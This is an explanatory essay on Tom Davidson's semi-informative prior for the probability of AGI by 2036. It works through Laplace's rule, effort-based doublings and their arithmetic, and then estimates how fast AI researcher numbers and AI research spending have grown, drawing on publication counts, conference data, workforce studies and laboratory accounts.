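# Projected growth in AI research effort and the probability of AGI through the 2030s

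## Counting AI research in doublings instead of years

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the whole range of mental work that people do. It has been a central aim of AI research since the field began, by most accounts at Dartmouth in 1956. Many forecasts of when it will arrive start from the technology. Ajeya Cotra, for example, estimated how much computation it might take to train a system with transformative effects, and when someone could afford that much. Tom Davidson, her colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), left the technology out in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He asked how likely AGI should look to someone who knew little more than how much effort people had put into it and that they had not yet succeeded.

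Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 4% if each calendar year has an equal chance of success. It rises to about 8% if the chance is instead equal for each given percentage increase in the research done so far, because the field has been growing fast.

He defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Either a single system or a collection of narrow systems that together cover all the tasks would qualify. The cost condition rules out a program that matches a good accountant but costs ten times as much.

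### What the prior leaves out

A prior is a probability that someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence. A doctor uses one when she starts from how common a disease is before reading the patient's test results. To explain his prior, Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and receives one update a year on how much AI research and computation there has been so far and whether AGI exists yet. He asks what this person should believe in 2021.

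The recluse may use the common knowledge that science and engineering have a long record of reaching ambitious goals, that most relevant experts think AGI is possible in principle, and that projects of this size rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson excludes information about AI research methods and what AI systems can do. He also excludes estimates of how far along the field is and how much computation AGI would need, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, and AI researchers' opinions about when AGI will arrive.

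He acknowledges that this excludes a lot of evidence, which some people consider the most important there is, and says that the more someone trusts that evidence, the less they should rely on his numbers. He also thought the prior was too high for the years just after 2020, because the systems of the time were clearly nowhere near AGI. When he added the assumption that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his overall estimate for 2036 (a weighted mix of several priors) fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. The exclusion also means that AI systems released since 2021 do not raise the prior, however capable they are. They affect it only through whether any of them counts as AGI.

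### Laplace's rule and the four settings

The method goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the N days so far. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100% even after three days, which is too confident. Laplace instead treated each day as a trial, meaning one chance for the event to happen, with the same unknown probability of success each day. He assumed that, before any observations, every value of that probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely. His rule of succession then gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for another sunrise after N in a row, which is 4/5 after three. You can remember the formula by adding two imaginary days before the first real one, one with a sunrise and one without, and then dividing sunrises by days.

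A trial is a unit of time or effort that counts as one chance of producing AGI, and every trial so far has failed. Davidson first uses a calendar year as the trial and counts 64 failures from 1956 to the end of 2020. With the imaginary success and the imaginary failure added, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. The chance that all sixteen years to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 80%. Laplace's rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

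He thinks this is far too high, because in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work and 91% within ten years. Those odds are too high for the start of an ambitious research project, and an estimate that starts so high is still too high after 64 years without AGI. The rule also gives different answers for different lengths of trial, even when the facts are the same. With two-year trials the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide from a research institute that studies trends in AI, makes the same two objections.

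Davidson's repair keeps Laplace's method but turns its fixed assumptions into four settings that the forecaster has to choose.

The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the first trial, before any failure. Laplace's rule fixes it at one half. For calendar years Davidson prefers something between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, which with his other usual settings means even odds of success within the first 299 years. He got there by comparing AGI with four groups of cases:

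- Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years, but they are all successes, so he corrects for that and suggests 1/300 as a conservative value and 1/50 as an optimistic one.
- Technologies that transformed work and society. These are rare enough to suggest a ceiling of about 1/130.
- Other ambitious technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. A value above 1/100 for each of them would predict an implausible flood of breakthroughs.
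- Well-known mathematical conjectures. An unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of falling in the next year of work.

He calls all of these arguments fairly weak, and says that one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. (Readers who go to Epoch AI for a summary should know that it gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That is his calendar-year estimate for AGI by 2036. The first-trial probability behind it is 1/300, or about 0.3%.)

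The number of virtual successes controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. The name comes from the imaginary observations in Laplace's rule. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the estimate to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the last two results unreasonable. If the yearly chance were 1/100, a hundred failures in a row would happen about 37% of the time, so they should lower the estimate somewhat, but not drastically. He uses one virtual success in most of his calculations and regards anything from a half to one as sensible.

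The start date, usually 1956, is the year from which failed trials count. Davidson also tries 1945, the date of the first digital computer, and 2000, roughly when a very large budget could first have bought computing power comparable to a human brain's. With a first-trial probability as low as 1/300, the choice makes little difference, because a forecaster who expected a long wait learns little from a few more or fewer years of failure.

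The size of a trial makes little difference, provided the first-trial probability changes along with it. Someone who wants a 10% chance of success in the first twenty years can divide those years into months or into years and get practically the same forecast, because using months gives more trials with a smaller chance each. The quantity that the forecaster divides into trials does matter. A calendar-year prior gives every year of research the same unknown chance of success, while an effort-based prior gives the same unknown chance to every equal percentage increase in the research done so far. Davidson also tries a version that counts computation.

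### Why one per cent more research is the unit

Davidson cites a count of 22,400 people publishing AI research in 2019, and for rough calculations he assumes there were ten researchers in 1956. Given that growth, it seems odd for a calendar-year prior to give 1957 and 2019 the same chance of AGI.

So he counts cumulative effort, the total researcher-years of AI research done up to a given date. A researcher-year is one person's work for a year. His preferred trial is a 1% increase in that total, so a trial takes 10 researcher-years when the total is 1,000 and 10,000 when it is a million.

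If every 1% increase in cumulative research effort has the same chance p of producing AGI, then all doublings are equally likely to produce it. Seventy successive 1% increases almost exactly double a quantity, and the chance that at least one of them produces AGI is 1 − (1 − p)^70, which doesn't depend on the starting point. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 is therefore as likely to produce AGI as going from one million to two million. "Doubling" on its own will always mean a doubling of cumulative effort.

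The true chance of reaching AGI, which nobody knows, stays the same from one doubling to the next. A forecaster's estimate of that chance falls each time a doubling passes without AGI, just as it does with calendar years.

Davidson starts his argument for counting in percentages with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises the level of technology: dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ. Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present work. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make today's researchers more productive, and if it is below zero, new ideas have become harder to find. Davidson assumes that φ is less than 1 because the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate,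 and with a larger φ the advance would have sped up. Under that assumption, adding up progress over time gives A = k × R^m, where R is cumulative effort, k is a constant and m = 1/(1 − φ). A 1% increase in cumulative effort then always raises the level of technology by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, m is 2 and the rise is 2.01%. Davidson does not know even the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI requires, which could be twice what people have done so far or a thousand times as much. He therefore gives each 1% rise in technology the same chance of producing AGI, which spreads his uncertainty over several orders of magnitude.

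I would not want the equation to get too much of the credit.

The evidence from economics bears on φ, but no comparable evidence supports the assumption that each 1% improvement in technology has an equal chance of producing AGI. Davidson acknowledges that this is not a trivial claim. Giving each researcher-year the same chance instead would concentrate the probability in a narrow range of years if the field grows exponentially, and he sees no grounds for such precision. A known limitation of his unit is that it treats a thousand people working for one year as equal to a hundred people working for ten, which leaves out whatever research gains from having more time.

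### How to calculate the doublings

The remaining task is to turn a forecast of the workforce into a number of doublings. Let r be the number of researchers today, R the cumulative effort so far, and g the future growth rate of the workforce. The rate is a continuous one, so growth of 11% a year means g = ln 1.11, or about 0.104. After t years there will be r × e^(gt) researchers. Adding up their work from now until year T gives the new effort, and therefore:

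Effort after T years = R + r(e^(gT) − 1)/g

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between that total and R:

Doublings = log₂[1 + (r/R) × (e^(gT) − 1)/g]

If the workforce does not grow at all, the new effort is simply r × T.

Past research affects the calculation only through r/R, this year's research as a share of all research so far. In a field that has grown at a steady rate for a long time, this share equals the growth rate. The cases below assume this equality because the true starting total is uncertain. According to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy edition, Davidson similarly assumes that the field was already growing steadily in 1956, which implies a small amount of earlier research. Without that earlier research, the first researcher-year would have been an infinite percentage increase. With ten researchers in 1956 and growth of 11% a year, the assumption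 implies about 96 researcher-years of earlier work.

A field of 10,000 researchers that has grown by 11% a year for a long time has a cumulative effort of 10,000/0.104, or about 96,000 researcher-years. If that growth continues, cumulative effort also grows by 11% a year, so it doubles about every 6.6 years, and about ten and a half of Davidson's 1% trials occur each year. With steady growth, an effort-based prior therefore has the same number of trials every year, like a calendar-year prior, and the growth rate determines that number.

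Suppose instead that the workforce stays at 10,000. The first doubling, which requires another 96,000 researcher-years, then takes just under ten years, only about three years longer than if growth had continued. The delay is short because a fast-growing field has done most of its work recently, so its current yearly effort is large compared with its past total. Later doublings are delayed much more. The next requires 192,000 researcher-years, which takes 19 years, and the one after that takes 38.

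Faster growth also takes time to have its full effect. In one case in Open Philanthropy's footnotes, the workforce grows by 11% a year until 2020 and by 16% a year from then on. By the formula above, cumulative effort grows by about 11.3% in the first year after the change and approaches 16% only gradually. Its first doubling after 2020 takes 6.0 years, compared with 4.7 in a field that had always grown at 16%.

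| Workforce after a history of 11% growth | Years to first doubling | Years to second doubling | Doublings in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's size | 9.6 | 28.7 | 1.0 |
| Keeps growing at 11% a year | 6.6 | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| Speeds up to 16% a year | 6.0 | 11.2 | 1.8 |

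## How fast the number of AI researchers has grown

In 2021, Davidson had no yearly headcount of AI researchers to put into this formula. Instead, in the appendix "Empirical data on number of AI researchers", he listed measures that should grow at roughly the same rate as the workforce. These grew by 3% to 21% a year.

He preferred the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which had risen by an average of 11.4% a year over twenty years. This figure, the source of the 11% in the examples above, comes from the 2019 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly collection of AI statistics. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018. In data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, AI publications grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year in the last ten of those years. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an unpublished article on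 Laplace's rule, put the growth in the number of researchers between 3% and 12% a year.

Two further estimates compare a recent headcount with the ten researchers that Davidson assumed for 1956. The 22,400 published researchers in 2019 imply growth of 13% a year. The Chinese company Tencent counted 200,000 researchers in 2017, which implies 17%. The second headcount is about nine times the first, but over sixty years that adds only four percentage points to the growth rate. Assuming a hundred researchers in 1956 instead of ten would lower the first estimate by a similar amount, to 9%. These rates are averages over about six decades, and growth in a single year can differ from them. The number of published researchers rose 19% in 2019.

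The OECD's 3% and the conferences' 21% cover almost the same years. A likely reason for the gap is that the largest conferences specialise in machine learning, which boomed in the 2010s, while a broad count of AI publications includes older branches of the field that did not boom. To account for this range, Davidson used 11% as his central value, 7% as a conservative one and 16% as an aggressive one.

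### Publications

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. The number grew by an average of 8.8% a year over that period, but by only 6.3% in the final year.

The 11.4% and 8.8% growth rates come from different counts, so they don't show that the field's growth has slowed. The series that Davidson used covered only peer-reviewed papers. Stanford HAI now takes its figures from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and uses a program to identify AI-related items by their titles and abstracts. Its count covers English-language work in computer science and includes about 62,500 items from preprint repositories, where researchers post papers with or without peer review.

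To estimate growth in researchers from growth in papers, a forecaster also needs to know how many papers each researcher writes. If the average researcher published 2% more papers every year, 8.8% growth in papers would mean about 6.7% growth in researchers. Longer author lists would raise that estimate, because the same number of papers would involve more people.

Language models make papers quicker to write, so a rise in publications since about 2023 is weaker evidence of new researchers than the same rise would have been in 2015. In June 2026 the chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, explained why they now required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, calling the use of AI to write papers an acute risk for peer review (NeurIPS, 2026).

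Publication counts also miss a lot of work at companies. Among the 2024 publications that Stanford HAI could attribute to a sector, universities produced 68% and companies 11.5%. Yet companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, including 42 from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, while universities built one. The developers of 80 of the 95 models did not release their training code, and the number of company papers among the hundred most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. A researcher who leaves a university for a laboratory that rarely publishes drops out of the count but continues to do AI research. Publication data therefore cover staff at the leading laboratories worst, which makes the measured growth too low.

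Other kinds of output have grown much faster. Patent offices granted 3,866 AI patents in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, an average increase of 29% a year, although the increase in the last year was 8.2%. Almost three quarters of the 2024 patents were Chinese, and patent rules differ between countries. The software site GitHub hosted about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, but only about 207,000 had attracted ten "stars" from other users. I doubt that either figure is closely related to the number of researchers.

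### Conferences

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference's main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 of them. The best available figure for 2017 is 3,240 submissions, from Joanne, a user of a web forum about peer review in computer science. These figures imply that submissions grew 27% a year from 2017 to 2025. (Joanne's own growth figure is 29%, because she used an estimate of roughly 25,000 submissions for 2025.) A page by the software vendor IntuitionLabs puts submissions in 2023 at roughly 13,330, which also implies growth of about 27% a year from then to 2025. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, received 19,797 submissions for its 2026 meeting, according to *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a post by root on the same forum.

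Submissions almost certainly overstate the growth in researchers. One person can submit several papers and can resubmit a rejected paper to another conference. NeurIPS rejected more than 16,000 papers in 2025, and any resubmitted to ICLR count in both totals. Authors may also have moved to the best-known conferences from smaller ones and from journals. The effect of language models on paper-writing applies here too.

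Conference attendance is closer to a count of people. According to a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025), 1,354 people came to the conference in 2010 and about 26,382 registered in 2025. That is average growth of 22% a year, close to the 21% that Davidson found for a group of large conferences in the 2010s.

For the recent past the answer depends heavily on the starting year, because the conference went online during the pandemic:

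| NeurIPS attendance in the starting year | Growth a year to 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2019: 13,000, before the pandemic | 12.5% |
| 2020: 22,823, online | 2.9% |
| 2022: 15,390, back in New Orleans | 19.7% |

The comparison with 2019 is the fairest of these. It improves a little if one leaves out the 2,366 people who registered to take part remotely in 2025, which brings the growth down to about 11% a year. (The fact sheet's figures for each location add up to about 27,300, which is more than its own total, so the first decimal place means nothing here.)

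Attendance at the conferences that Stanford HAI tracks totaled 101,120 in 2025, with people counted once for each conference they attended. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026), which republishes the series, notes that it combines in-person and online attendance, which makes years harder to compare. Conferences also attract recruiters, investors and students who never go into research. More of them come when a field becomes fashionable, so attendance probably grew faster than the research workforce in the boom years. The 2026 figure will also be hard to interpret, because NeurIPS has scheduled its December meeting in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, which may well attract people who would not have flown to San Diego.

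The 2025 fact sheet also lists 21,921 technical reviewers for this one conference, almost as many as the 22,400 published researchers Davidson cited for 2019. Growth partly explains this, but the 2019 figure must also have been a narrow count.

### Authors and AI workers by country

Several organisations have recently tried to count AI researchers directly. Stanford HAI uses data from the company Zeki, which identifies AI authors and inventors by their papers, datasets and models. In 2025 it found 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in the United Kingdom. The 21 countries in its chart, which do not include China, have about 523,000 in total.

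These counts can't be compared with older ones to calculate a growth rate. Going from 22,400 people in 2019 to 523,000 in 2025 would mean growth of 69% a year, which nothing else in the data supports. Nearly all of the difference must come from different definitions of a researcher.

Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), from a European think tank, shows how much the definition matters. Interface searched a database of online professional profiles and found about 1.6 million AI professionals in 84 countries in September 2025. A language model then sorted the profiles into three tiers:

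- Tier 0 is people with an interest in AI or a non-technical job in the industry.
- Tier 1 is software and data professionals who may use simple machine learning.
- Tier 2 is people who research, develop or apply deep learning, the family of methods behind today's leading systems.

Only tier 2 resembles a research workforce, and even that includes engineers who apply existing methods. Germany has just over 17,000 people in tier 2, more than 75,000 in tier 1 and almost 25,000 in tier 0. So a forecaster could put the number of AI researchers in Germany in a single year at 17,000 (tier 2), 48,520 (Zeki's authors and inventors) or about 117,000 (all three tiers).

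The estimates for India are even further apart. Interface estimates that India has over 16% of the worldwide AI workforce, or around 260,000 people, which is about five times Zeki's figure. India has more people in tiers 0 and 1 than any other country in the study, and its large software and IT support industry accounts for much of the gap.

The profile data also contain errors. The language model put 80 out of 100 test profiles in the right tier. People write their own profiles and may describe the same work differently when AI becomes fashionable. Interface reports that the number of LinkedIn members in the United Arab Emirates who added AI skills to their profiles rose 80-fold between 2016 and 2025. Some of them had learned something new, but treating this rise as growth in the workforce would greatly overstate that growth.

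China is the largest gap in these data. Chinese professionals make less use of the websites that Interface draws on, so neither Interface nor Zeki covers the country's domestic workforce. Interface mentions research that finds more than 500,000 technology workers in cities such as Beijing and Shanghai, but that figure isn't limited to AI. Publication counts give a better idea of China's share of AI research. Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024 to China and 7.3% to the United States. It could not determine a country for another 39%, and China's share of the publications with a known country is about 29%.

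Leaving China out could also distort the growth rate. The share of AI workers in the United States who earned their first degree in China fell from 10.6% to 7.7% between 2024 and 2025, and Interface found similar falls in France and Singapore. It attributes part of this to people returning home. A researcher who moves from California to Beijing drops out of the count while still working in AI, so profile data will understate worldwide growth if many people do this.

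### The American workforce in 2026

The most careful recent count is *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, by Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were working in AI development in March 2026.

The new estimate is meant to separate people who build AI systems from the much larger number who use AI in other jobs. CSET's earlier method counted everyone in a list of relevant occupations, which puts the country's AI workforce at nearly 28 million, more than fifty times the new estimate.

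In their new method, experts first read 1,023 job advertisements and labelled 230 as AI development jobs, based on the duties described as well as the job title. The researchers then wrote more than 60 rules for labelling advertisements automatically. One rule treats the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" as a sign of AI development. They applied the rules to 50,000 advertisements and used the results to train a classifier, a program that labels each advertisement as AI development or not.

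The classifier's scores on a test set of 108 advertisements imply that it found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly included seven others. The researchers then ran it on 484.6 million American job postings from January 2010 to February 2026. The classifier identified 1.6 million as AI development jobs, including 331,445 from 2025, or about 0.8% of that year's postings.

Finally, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated the number of AI developers in each occupation by multiplying the share of its postings that were for AI development by the number of people employed in it. The classifier marked 52% of data scientist postings as AI development, for example, so they would count 52,000 of every 100,000 data scientists as AI developers. Adding up the estimates for all occupations gives the 519,000.

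This estimate could be too high for two reasons. First, it assumes that people already in an occupation do the same mix of work as employers are now advertising for. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI jobs. If AI work is the growing part of an occupation, it will make up a larger share of vacancies than of existing jobs. Second, AI development jobs were 42% of the test set but only about 0.3% of all the postings the classifier sorted. A small error rate among hundreds of millions of ordinary advertisements could add many false positives, and a test on 108 advertisements is too small to measure that rate. On the other hand, the method leaves out people with no professional profile online, though there are probably few of them in AI.

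Even an accurate count of AI developers would be much larger than the number of researchers. The CSET definition covers anyone who contributes directly to designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying AI systems, which can include project managers and the people who write the surrounding software. Data scientists, data engineers, software developers and machine learning engineers account for nearly 45% of the postings, and senior managers make up a large part of the current workforce. An engineer who connects an existing model to a bank's customer service system counts as an AI developer, but her work does little to bring AGI closer. The boundary between developers and researchers is blurred, though, because engineers at the leading laboratories who never write a paper may contribute as much to progress as the scientists there.

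The study gives the size of the workforce at only one date, so it can't be used to calculate employment growth. Job postings allow a rough estimate of how fast advertised demand grew. About a fifth of all AI development postings since 2010 appeared in 2025, which is what steady growth of about 25% a year would produce, although postings fell in 2023 and began to recover in 2024. The database also had more postings overall in 2025 than in an average earlier year, so part of the increase is unrelated to AI. Postings measure hiring, which can grow much faster than the number of people employed.

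### New researchers and experienced ones

All of these measures count a newcomer and a veteran equally, as Davidson's researcher-years do. This matters most when growth speeds up. In a field that has always grown by 11% a year and that nobody ever leaves, 41% of researchers joined in the last five years and the average researcher has almost ten years' experience. At 25% a year, the figures are 67% and about four and a half years. Average experience would therefore fall in a field that moved from the first rate to the second. If experienced researchers achieve more, useful effort would then grow more slowly than the headcount.

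Average experience would instead rise if AI research followed the apparent pattern in software development, a neighbouring occupation. Interface cites figures showing that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers kept growing.

### A range for the growth rate

The table compares the measures. The last column gives the most likely error in using each figure as the growth rate of AI researchers.

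| Measure | Period | Growth a year | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers (Davidson) | Twenty years to about 2019 | 11.4% | Too high if papers per author rose |
| OECD publication count (Davidson) | 1980–2019 | 9%, but 3% in the last decade | Too low for machine learning |
| AI publications (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2024 | 8.8%, but 6.3% in the last year | Too low for companies; too high if papers per author rose |
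| NeurIPS attendance (NeurIPS) | 2010–2025 | 22% | Too high: outsiders, remote attendance |
| NeurIPS attendance in person (NeurIPS) | 2019–2025 | About 11% | Probably somewhat high |
| NeurIPS submissions (NeurIPS, Joanne) | 2017–2025 | 27% | Too high: repeat submissions, AI-written papers |
| US job postings (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita) | 2010–2025 | About 25%, if steady | Too high: hiring, wider group |

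A defensible estimate is that the number of AI researchers has grown by 8% to 15% a year over the last twenty years, which would make the workforce about 5 to 16 times as large as it was. The low end is slightly below the growth rate of publications, to allow for some increase in papers per author. The high end allows for company researchers who don't publish, but is well below the growth rate in the conference figures, much of which comes from the rise of machine learning within AI. Davidson's 11% still looks like a reasonable central value.

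Growth over the last five years is less certain, and the evidence doesn't support a range much narrower than 6% to 20% a year. The low end matches the latest annual rise in publications, and the high end matches the growth in NeurIPS attendance since 2022. In-person attendance since 2019 again suggests about 11%. Over five years, growth within this range would multiply the workforce by between 1.3 and 2.5. Publications suggest that growth has slowed and submissions suggest that it has accelerated, but both have become less reliable guides to the number of people, so neither is a good reason to move the central estimate far from 11%.

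## How fast spending on AI research has grown

A laboratory that doubles its research budget can hire more researchers, pay its existing ones more, or rent more computing for them. Only hiring increases headcount, so budgets can grow much faster than the workforce, as they have at the leading laboratories. Higher pay adds nothing to research if it only keeps staff from leaving for a competitor. More computing can make each researcher more productive, because someone who can run twenty experiments a week usually learns more than someone who has to wait for a machine.

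### Investment and data centres

Most of the large sums in the news are not research spending. Stanford HAI puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, 130% more than in 2024 and about forty times the 2013 figure, an average growth rate of 36% a year. But the total includes mergers, acquisitions and minority stakes, and when one company buys another, the money goes to the previous owners, not to research. The total is also erratic, falling by 44% between 2021 and 2023 even though ChatGPT came out during that period.

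Even money that investors put directly into an AI laboratory may remain unspent. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Spending on data centres is a poor measure too, because most of the world's AI computing is used for things other than research. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing had access to less than half of the worldwide total at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together owned about a third, but they also use their chips to serve cloud customers and to recommend posts and videos. This makes Google DeepMind's research costs hard to separate from the rest of Google's. Epoch AI's first guess is that the laboratory uses about half of Google's computing, and some of that must go to serving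 users.

### What the leading laboratories spend on research

OpenAI's accounts cover two full years, but the company has not published them. The journalist Ed Zitron took the figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* from audited documents he had seen. The Financial Times confirmed them in *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter.

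OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, an increase of 146%. Its total costs in 2025 were $34 billion. The other $15 billion or so went mainly to running its models for customers and to sales and marketing. Using total costs would therefore overstate the 2025 research budget by more than 75%.

Computing was the largest part of OpenAI's research budget. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, and Zitron believes most of this went toward training models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024. Only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest went toward experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. Well-known estimates of the cost of training a particular model therefore leave out most of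 the computing that researchers use.

The $5 billion figure is uncertain. It comes partly from press reports of OpenAI's spending. Elsewhere, Epoch AI cites projections for the same year that list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", but it isn't sure what the second item means.

Anthropic's costs are better documented because the company published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The table uses the breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The first two rows come from the prospectus, and Tom's Hardware estimated the last two.

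| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |

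Anthropic's spending on research computing grew about twice as fast as its spending on serving paying customers, and rose from about half to two thirds of the total, even though its revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period. Part of the reason is that Anthropic did not have enough computing to meet demand, and would presumably have spent more on serving customers if it had. The company runs all its computing as one shared pool, so the split could change quickly, and it does not disclose how it divides the pool.

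Epoch AI had relied on press reports to estimate Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion for computing. The company's prospectus put operating expenses at $12.65 billion and computing costs at $7.33 billion, triple those of 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The estimate was therefore close for computing but almost a quarter too low for total expenses.

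Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025. MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of that year. Both companies spent about two and a half to three times as much on research computing as on all their employees, including those who do no research.

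### Official statistics

A few fast-growing laboratories are a biased sample of the field. They are famous because they grew, and some of the money they attract might otherwise have gone to research elsewhere. Official surveys avoid this problem, but they are published years after the spending they measure.

The main American survey comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a government agency. NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* puts AI research and development by businesses in the United States at $37.0 billion in 2022, about 5% of the $691.5 billion that businesses spent on research of every kind. The companies themselves paid for $33.4 billion of the AI research, and outside funders paid for the rest.

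NCSES reports that companies with ten or more employees "funded" $29 billion of AI research in 2021. Spending grew by 28% the following year if that figure covers all the research they carried out, or by 15% if it covers only what they paid for themselves. Both rates are far above the 4.4% growth in all business research between 2022 and 2023 reported in NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*.

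A one-year change in this survey has a wide margin of error. More than half of the 2022 estimate for AI comes from filling in and reweighting data for companies that did not answer. The survey's definition of AI research is also broad. Manufacturers account for a third of the total, including $222 million from the food industry, and little of that spending is likely to bring AGI closer.

The 2022 survey came before most of the recent growth at the laboratories. OpenAI's 2025 research budget alone was more than half the American total for 2022. Adding that budget to the 2022 total gives growth of 15% a year over the three years, if we ignore OpenAI's comparatively small spending in 2022 and assume that no other company increased its spending. Other companies clearly did spend more, so the true rate is almost certainly higher.

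### From dollars to effective researchers

Four economists, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, turned research budgets into a kind of headcount in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided spending by the wage of a skilled worker:

Effective researchers = research spending / yearly wage of a skilled worker

A laboratory that spends $10 million when the skilled wage is $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, however many people it employs. If it pays one scientist three times the usual wage, she counts as three researchers, which makes sense if she is three times as productive. Equipment counts as the number of people the laboratory could have hired with the same money. Davidson's figure of 4.3% annual growth for a typical research field comes from this method.

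Dividing spending by the skilled wage also removes ordinary wage growth from the trend. If spending rises by 20% and the wage by 4%, the number of effective researchers rises by about 15% (1.20/1.04 − 1).

The example below applies this method to OpenAI's figures, assuming a skilled wage of $100,000 in 2024 and a 4% rise in 2025. The starting wage affects the number of effective researchers but not how fast that number grows. To exclude spending on computing, the example subtracts Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for 2024 and the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for research in 2025.

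| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 146% |
| Effective researchers | 78,100 | 184,400 | 136% |
| Research spending without computing | $2.81 billion | $8.59 billion | 206% |
| Effective researchers without computing | 28,100 | 82,600 | 194% |

Research spending rose by $11.37 billion. Extra computing accounts for $5.59 billion of the increase and wage growth for $0.33 billion. The remaining $5.45 billion, or 48%, came from other factors.

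The growth rate is higher without computing than with it. This difference may not be real, because the 2024 estimate of computing comes from a different source than the 2025 payment. If OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost $4 billion instead of $5 billion, the number of effective researchers excluding computing grew by 117%, less than the 136% for the whole budget. The remainder for 2025 could also include data, computing from suppliers other than Microsoft, and other purchases.

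A larger problem is that OpenAI's researchers do not earn ordinary skilled wages. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that the company's stock-based pay exceeded $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the figure for a year earlier. Some of the increase went to additional employees and some probably to larger awards per person, but the formula counts both as more research. If OpenAI's pay per person rose by 50% in 2025 with no change in what each person achieved, the growth in the last row of the table falls from 194% to 104%, and with the $4 billion estimate it falls to 50%. The accounts are therefore compatible with research staff growth as low as 50% or as high as 194%.

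Correcting for pay matters less across a whole economy, where AI specialists are a smaller share of the people who do the research. Assuming the same 4% wage growth, the official American figures for 2022 imply that the number of effective researchers grew by 11% or 23%, depending on what NCSES meant by "funded".

### Spending plans to 2030

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI gave investors a compute spending target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and raised it to $856 billion in a July presentation. The higher figure became public because the Financial Times saw the presentation. It is OpenAI's own forecast, but the company has not confirmed it publicly and declined to comment on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030* (the title is in Singapore dollars).

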